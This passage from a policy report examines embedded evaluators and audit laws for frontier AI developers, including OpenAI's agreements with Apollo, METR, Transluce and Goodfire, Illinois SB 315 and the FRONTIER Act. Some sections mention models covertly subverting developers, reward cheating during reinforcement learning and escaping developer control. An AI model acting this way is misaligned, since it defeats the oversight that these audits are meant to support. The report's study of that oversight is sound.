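| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, a government body | A senior employee, then the board; later also government |

The quarterly report would set out the scope, findings, evidence, limitations and any recommendations that the developer has not yet acted on. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. The report would be quarterly because an annual one would often describe models that the developer no longer used.

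To reassure developers worried about their reputations, Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. This would bring back the problem of suppressed failures, since readers would see only reports on companies that chose not to withdraw. There is a reason to raise the option, though, because an evaluator's notes can end up in court. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedding is voluntary, a company can avoid that risk by refusing to take part.

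Apollo Research takes a narrower approach, built around claims. In its work at OpenAI it will assess four:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Ajeya Cotra worried about the word "auditing" because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. These four claims partly address that worry. One genuine counterexample would refute the third, but the second is vaguer because someone has to decide how demanding a test must be to count as strong.

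Confirming the third claim would be much harder than refuting it. Suppose Larkspur's staff gave its agents 10 million tasks last quarter, and an assessor examines 30,000 of them at random and finds no attempt at subversion. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, but there could still have been up to 1,000 attempts, or 2,000 if the assessor overlooks half of them. Internal monitoring could narrow the search to suspicious cases, but the result would then depend on the monitoring, which is why the fourth claim matters to the third.

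### What Anthropic has put in place

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators can watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

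This arrangement provides close to the access Amodei promised, but its independence is weak. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture could therefore lose that business as well as the evaluation contract if it publishes something damaging. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the same day as the announcement, would rule out an evaluator with significant other business of this kind. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict.

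METR, which has had employee-level access since October, is Anthropic's other main evaluator. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses payment, but this answers only part of the objection, since personal ties can influence evaluators even without payment.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation alongside the voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken, so Amodei no longer seems content with promises. Apart from Anthropic and OpenAI, no developer appears to have named an embedded evaluator.

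### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table draws on press reports and on statements by OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. A dash means that none of these sources gives the term.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
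| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Length | Four months, with six people | – | Six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 | – |
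| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Contact with staff | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | – | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Works at OpenAI, mainly for its researchers |
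| Right to publish | Two reports | Findings | Findings, but no results on internal-only models | "Learnings and findings" as the work goes on |
| Redaction by OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. It can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, so it is a good subject for METR to study. METR can set its own priorities within the one run that the agreement covers. But it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

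Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests more than its models, looking for gaps in what the tests cover. This could be valuable because OpenAI uses the tests in its safety arguments. The planned second stage would add information on how test results influence the decision to release a model, something few outsiders have seen at any developer.

Goodfire's work looks much more like a contractor's. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. A firm that helps a developer debug its training is a second party, however good its work is. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

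Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. Under one unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Suppose Larkspur has the same agreement with an assessor, and an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a weekend. The assessor can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask Larkspur for confirmation. If Larkspur declines, the assessor may say only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions.

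The rule is defensible, because employees can be mistaken and an auditor would also want to corroborate a remark before relying on it. But it gives the developer control over the facts that are hardest to corroborate, which are those about events that left no record.

### Objections to the OpenAI agreements

Several researchers complained that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she added, meaning the messaging tool staff use. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

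If an OpenAI employee who is not on the company's approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management could hardly use that channel. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. By contrast, METR could contact volunteers in private during its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

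Mowshowitz objects instead that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the primary job of an embedded evaluator. It was also the first job on Amodei's list. The four assessments will cover models, training and tests, and all could be completed without anyone checking whether OpenAI's managers followed the company's safety framework when they released Astra. Mowshowitz also criticises the engagements as short pilots; an evaluator who leaves after six weeks cannot see how the company responds to a problem found in the fifth week.

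OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

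The point about standards is true, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But it explains less than it seems to, because the Forum's letter and the GovAI paper had both been public for about two months. Altman had also set his own standard, and OpenAI employees presumably have access to Slack. The promise to deepen access is a better answer, and the planned second stage for Transluce partly supports it. Outsiders will be able to judge that promise in 2027.

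The missing Slack access also matters more for some questions than for others. METR can learn most of what it needs about one training run from checkpoints and transcripts, but someone checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments would need to know what staff said to each other when a test went badly. The critics' two main complaints are therefore connected, because the agreements leave out whether OpenAI keeps those commitments and also limit access to the conversations that would be the best evidence of it.

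Assessors had little power to insist on more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. For example, Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. The signatories asked for the same access as senior employees, but two months later Transluce accepted considerably less from OpenAI. It may reasonably have decided that the public would learn more from six weeks of limited access than from none.

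### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 8 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the agreements, three safety researchers published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI the week before. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on keeping models' reasoning readable across the industry. Jasmine Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow down AI development.

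The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave him, orally and without details, was how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

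OpenAI says an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reported in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was or what else the researchers did. It says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include continuing to work with outside researchers.

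Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons for keeping the details private. But the case could make embedded evaluation harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees now know that colleagues who dealt closely with METR lost their jobs over the handling of information, but not what exactly led to the dismissals, so the safest response is to tell assessors as little as possible. The Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them.

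Korbak has since criticised the November agreements too. In a post that Boise State Public Radio quotes, he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors see what an employee can see and are not simply "hired to do a specific job". This is too strong as a general claim about audits, because most auditors are hired to do a specific job, but it is a fairer description of what Altman promised.

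### The agreements and the seven conditions

Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closest to meeting the seven conditions for an audit. It has a defined subject, and its four claims give readers an idea beforehand of what failure would look like, which most pilot evaluations do not. Its criteria are still incomplete, because the published terms do not say how much testing would be enough or how reliably a safeguard must detect subversion. METR and Transluce also have defined subjects, but neither has a published threshold for failure. If Transluce called OpenAI's tests thorough or patchy, readers would have no standard for checking that judgement.

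The assessors differ more in independence than in any other condition. METR accepts no payment from developers for its assessments. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic, so neither would meet a strict standard of independence. All of them depend on the developer to invite them back.

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being assessed. Apollo can probably examine what training rewarded, because it gets the results of training runs along with the rewards and the models' reasoning. For its claim about internal use, it will need to know how much of that use the records cover. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. An accountant facing such a limit would have to decide whether the remaining evidence could support a conclusion. Apollo has at least reserved the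 right to list the questions it could not assess. METR's access at Anthropic is broader than anything in the OpenAI agreements.

Apollo will publish its conclusions and their limitations, but nobody has announced a formal level of assurance for any of this work. Four months with six people is within the range of an AAL-1 audit. The assessors had desks at OpenAI, but that is not a reason to assume a higher level of assurance.

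Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve the text. OpenAI can no longer ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. It can still redact the evidence and decline to confirm what employees said, so readers may be unable to check a critical conclusion. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which amounts to a veto over that part of its work.

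No professional body or regulator is responsible for reviewing the work of embedded evaluators. If Accenture overlooked a serious flaw at Anthropic, or Apollo wrongly cleared a training run, readers of their reports would have to discover the mistake some other way. The GovAI paper proposes making a senior employee of the developer formally responsible for answering the evaluators' findings, and sending unresolved concerns to the board, but these measures would hold only the developer accountable.

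## Audits of AI developers required by law

Embedded evaluators work at a developer by invitation. Illinois is the first American state to require something comparable by law. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. California has created a system for approving AI auditors, but no developer has to use it. The European Union has a code of practice that asks for outside evaluation but allows two broad exceptions.

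No frontier developer appears to have undergone a compulsory audit of its AI safety work yet. The Illinois audit duty has not started, and the federal bill is not law. Some developers, such as Google and Meta, must have their financial accounts audited because they are listed companies, but these audits do not cover whether their models are dangerous.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Like earlier laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to adopt a safety framework and report serious incidents. It also requires them to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the California and New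 York laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

The Act covers companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a year without an audit counted as one violation, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost roughly as much as that penalty, so the penalty alone might not persuade a developer that feared a bad report to get an audit.

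The rules on independence and publication are stronger than those in most of the voluntary work. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by a technology vendor, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer could still redact too much, but it could not lawfully withhold an unfavorable report altogether.

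### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two laws on which Illinois modelled its own, do not require developers to undergo audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that legislators in both states considered an audit requirement but left it out of the final laws. A bill in the New York State Senate would add outside checks to the RAISE Act. It defines a "third party verifier" as someone, other than a developer's affiliate, whom the developer engages to verify that the developer complies with its own framework.

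In September 2026 California took a different approach and regulated the auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organisations". These are AI auditors that have shown the agency they can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable methods for doing so. An earlier version, described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a new state commission to designate them.

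The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, lets these organisations accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Their operations and management must be independent of those companies. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, which covers its own methods, governance and funding rather than its findings about any company.

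SB 813 states that no developer has to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from its model, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence under the law.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The 2025 version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defined a "covered audit" as one required by state statute. California has no such statute for frontier developers, so a registry limited to covered audits would have had little effect on them at first. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both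 bills as complementary.

Together, the two laws could help with accountability, the condition that the voluntary pilots met least often. A state agency will be able to suspend or terminate a verification organisation's designation for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. But this sanction would apply only to assessors that chose to seek designation, and a developer could hire one that had not.

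### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

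Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access after release, to help detect problems that appear in use. The first of these commitments has two exceptions:

- A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.
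- It can also go without if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating a full evaluation for a slightly smaller copy of an old model would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a company cannot hire evaluators when none are available. But in each case the developer makes the first judgement about whether the exception applies. If Larkspur says its new model is no more dangerous than its last one, that claim excuses it from an outside evaluation, even though an outside evaluation would be the best way to check the claim.

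The outside evaluators also do not have to judge the developer against criteria or give a conclusion for others to rely on. They test the model, and the developer uses the results in the report it sends to the EU's AI Office. The code therefore creates a duty to obtain an evaluation, not an audit. The code has more legal weight than a purely voluntary pilot because the European Commission can enforce the Act on which it is based.

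### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, these thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

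The bill's spending test would cover companies that the Illinois law does not. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion training models would be a large developer under the bill but would fall well below the Illinois threshold.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, but the developer could restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

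The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report would also disclose the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor would have to sign it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could make redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but would have to justify each one.

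For very large developers, the bill adds a second examination by a federally licensed "independent verification organisation", or IVO. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licences. The IVO's main task, which is broader than verifying claims, would be to continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for models that the company uses only internally.

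The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

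An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay or soften it before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.

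### Compliance and adequacy

The bill's two examinations are a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own rules, and an adequacy assessment, which evaluates whether those rules and the resulting safeguards are good enough.

Suppose Larkspur is now a very large developer and has made two promises about pathogens in its published framework. Before releasing a model, Larkspur will test whether the model can guide an amateur through 50 steps of laboratory work, and will withhold the model if it succeeds at more than 40. Larkspur will also run a safety filter that blocks at least half of dangerous requests. The new model succeeds at 35 steps, and the filter blocks 45 of every 100 dangerous requests in the first trial. Larkspur improves the filter until it blocks 55, then releases the model.

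The compliance auditor reads the test logs, reruns part of the laboratory test, checks the filter on the released model, and interviews the managers who approved the release. Everything matches the framework, so the auditor correctly reports that Larkspur has substantially complied.

The IVO reaches a different conclusion from the same facts. A model that can guide an amateur through 35 of the 50 steps may already be a serious danger, and Larkspur has not explained why the limit is 40. The filter is also easy to beat. If it misses 45% of dangerous requests and a user tries five different wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.55^5, or about 95%, provided that the attempts are independent. Larkspur therefore fails this examination, although it passed the first. The IVO reports a material weakness and recommends a lower limit and a much stronger filter.

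Conversely, a rival might promise to test its safeguards weekly but test them only monthly, and still have excellent safeguards. It would fail the compliance audit, at least on that promise, but could pass the adequacy assessment.

If the only examination is a compliance audit, a developer can make it easier to pass by promising less. The rival would have passed if it had promised monthly tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking a promise in the framework could cost up to $1 million a day, which gives lawyers a reason to remove ambitious promises. The bill would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and by requiring a developer that made a significant change to publish a justification within 30 days. But the bill itself only requires a framework to identify thresholds and doesn't specify how strict they should be. Unless the minimum requirements did,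 Larkspur's limit of 40 steps could satisfy them.

Adequacy is more useful to know about but harder to judge. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected yearly loss is $10 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, which is less than the benefits, but $100 billion if the chance is 1 in 100, which is more. Researchers have no agreed way to tell which of these probabilities is right for a new kind of accident, so two IVOs could disagree about the same model.

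The bill deals with this partly through licensing. Each IVO applying for a licence would have to submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intended to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. An IVO would therefore have to set its criteria before it examined any developer. Criteria could still differ between IVOs, and since developers choose which IVO to retain, they might look for the most lenient. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then ignored.

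The compliance auditors would not need a licence, but they would need to have demonstrated competence and to follow generally accepted auditing practice. IVOs would face much closer oversight, but the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The main sanction for ordinary negligence would be losing the licence.

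### What happens after a failed assessment

If an IVO made an adverse finding, the bill's verification section would not directly require Larkspur to strengthen the filter. Larkspur would have to describe what it was doing to carry out the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO could tell the government that this was too little. The bill would fine very large developers up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, or misrepresenting facts in their responses, but it does not list inadequate safeguards among the violations.

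The Under Secretary could partly fill this gap, because the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs) and was the source of California's SB 813, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools between these two stages. It says officials should be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026). Larkspur's filter is an example of such a gap, because the weakness is serious but an IVO might not be able to say that disaster is about to happen.

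### The laws and the bill compared

The table separates the FRONTIER Act's two examinations because they have different examiners and criteria.

| | Who is covered | Who may examine | Criteria | Who receives the report | Penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | An independent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance by the developer, which must adopt its own safety framework | State emergency agency and attorney general; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
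| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors; no developer has to undergo an audit | Verification organisations designated by the state (SB 813); registered auditors (AB 1405) | State criteria for the verification organisations, not for AI models | State agency and legislature, on the organisations' methods only | None for a developer that goes without an audit | SB 813 from 1 January 2027; designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
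| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Qualified independent external evaluators | The code's rules for evaluations; the developer decides what risk is acceptable | EU AI Office, through the developer's own report | None in the code; under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties under the Act since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
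| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer's published framework | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
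| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | A federally licensed IVO | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, judged by methods in the IVO's approved plan | Under Secretary and developer at the same time; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day, but not for inadequacy itself | One year after the first licence for an IVO with capacity |

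Only the last of these would require someone other than the developer to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The Illinois audit has the firmest legal basis because it is already law, but an auditor there could find that a developer fully complies with a framework as weak as Larkspur's.

### Supporters and opponents

Outside audits have broad support. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named third-party auditing as one of the ideas that both the large developers and safety advocates support. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended the bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) by saying that it focuses on a handful of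 companies.

OpenAI's endorsement is partial. MultiState reports that the company backed the common framework of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In September 2026 it went further and called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. But while all three state laws require transparency and incident reporting, only Illinois requires an audit. A company can therefore support the common framework, even as a mandatory national standard, without accepting that an outsider should judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

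Much of the opposition to the federal bill concerns its effect on state laws rather than its provisions on audits. Section 9 would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. Obernolte defends the clause by arguing that developers should have one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules.

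The clause follows a much larger draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the three-year block to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

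For audits, the trade is better than the worst case that critics of the June draft described, because the FRONTIER Act would replace the Illinois audit with a similar one and add an adequacy assessment for the largest companies. But states could not require a stricter audit. If the federal agency licensed few IVOs or wrote weak rules, Illinois would have lost its own audit and have no way to make up for it.

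### Too few assessors

Another worry is that only a few organisations will be able to get a licence and will become a bottleneck. The same problem has already limited embedded evaluation. Licensing could make it worse, because an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and many people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that make them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the government itself to review models before release, said outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews.

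The bill addresses this mainly by delaying the duty, so that a very large developer would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to accept an engagement. IVOs could also subcontract specialised parts of an assessment, such as tests for biological weapons, while remaining responsible for the whole. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entering the market. The protection from lawsuits may also attract more applicants.

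These provisions would help, but the delay has a flaw. Suppose five companies count as very large and the Under Secretary licenses a single IVO with enough staff for two of them. That license starts the one-year delay for all five. If no other IVO has appeared by the end of it, three companies will be in breach of the law. The clause has no exemption for a developer that cannot find an IVO. The European code does, though it risks excusing companies that did not search hard. Congress could avoid both problems by starting the duty only when the licensed IVOs together had room for every covered developer.

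A shortage of IVOs would not by itself block the release of new models, because the bill does not require an IVO's approval before a launch. An overworked IVO would produce late or shallow reports, and the developer could carry on in the meantime. A shortage would also help IVOs stay independent, since a developer with only one available IVO could not threaten to hire a more lenient one. But the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke the licence of an IVO that nobody could replace, and revocation is the bill's main means of holding IVOs to account.

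Illinois faces a simpler version of the problem because its auditors only have to check compliance. Firms have about a year and a half to build capacity between the law's signing in July 2026 and the first audits in 2028.

### The bill's progress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day the bill was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. As of 17 September, the bill was still in Energy and Commerce. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that the House might vote in December on a package combining it with other AI bills.

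Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

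Even if the bill passed quickly, it would not produce an adequacy assessment soon. If the July text became law on 1 February 2027, large developers would have until February 2028 to retain their first compliance auditors and publish the frameworks those auditors would judge them against. A developer that waited until the last day to publish would have almost no conduct to audit. The licensing rules for IVOs would be due at the end of July 2027. If the Under Secretary licensed an IVO the same day, very large developers would have to retain one by the end of July 2028, and the first report might not arrive until January 2029.

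## What a legal mandate changes: evidence from compulsory audits elsewhere

A law can force a company to be audited, but outsiders have little reason to trust the result if the company can pick a lenient auditor or if nobody checks the auditor's work. Governments already require audits of polluting factories, hiring software, large online platforms and company accounts. None of these is much like a frontier AI model, but a frontier developer would have much the same relationship with its auditor and regulator as these companies have with theirs, and the existing systems show what tends to go wrong.

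### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, required yearly pollution audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

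The compulsory audits still produced bad information. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

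Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a trial at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, about half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the auditors' readings.
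- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers re-measure pollution at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

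The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

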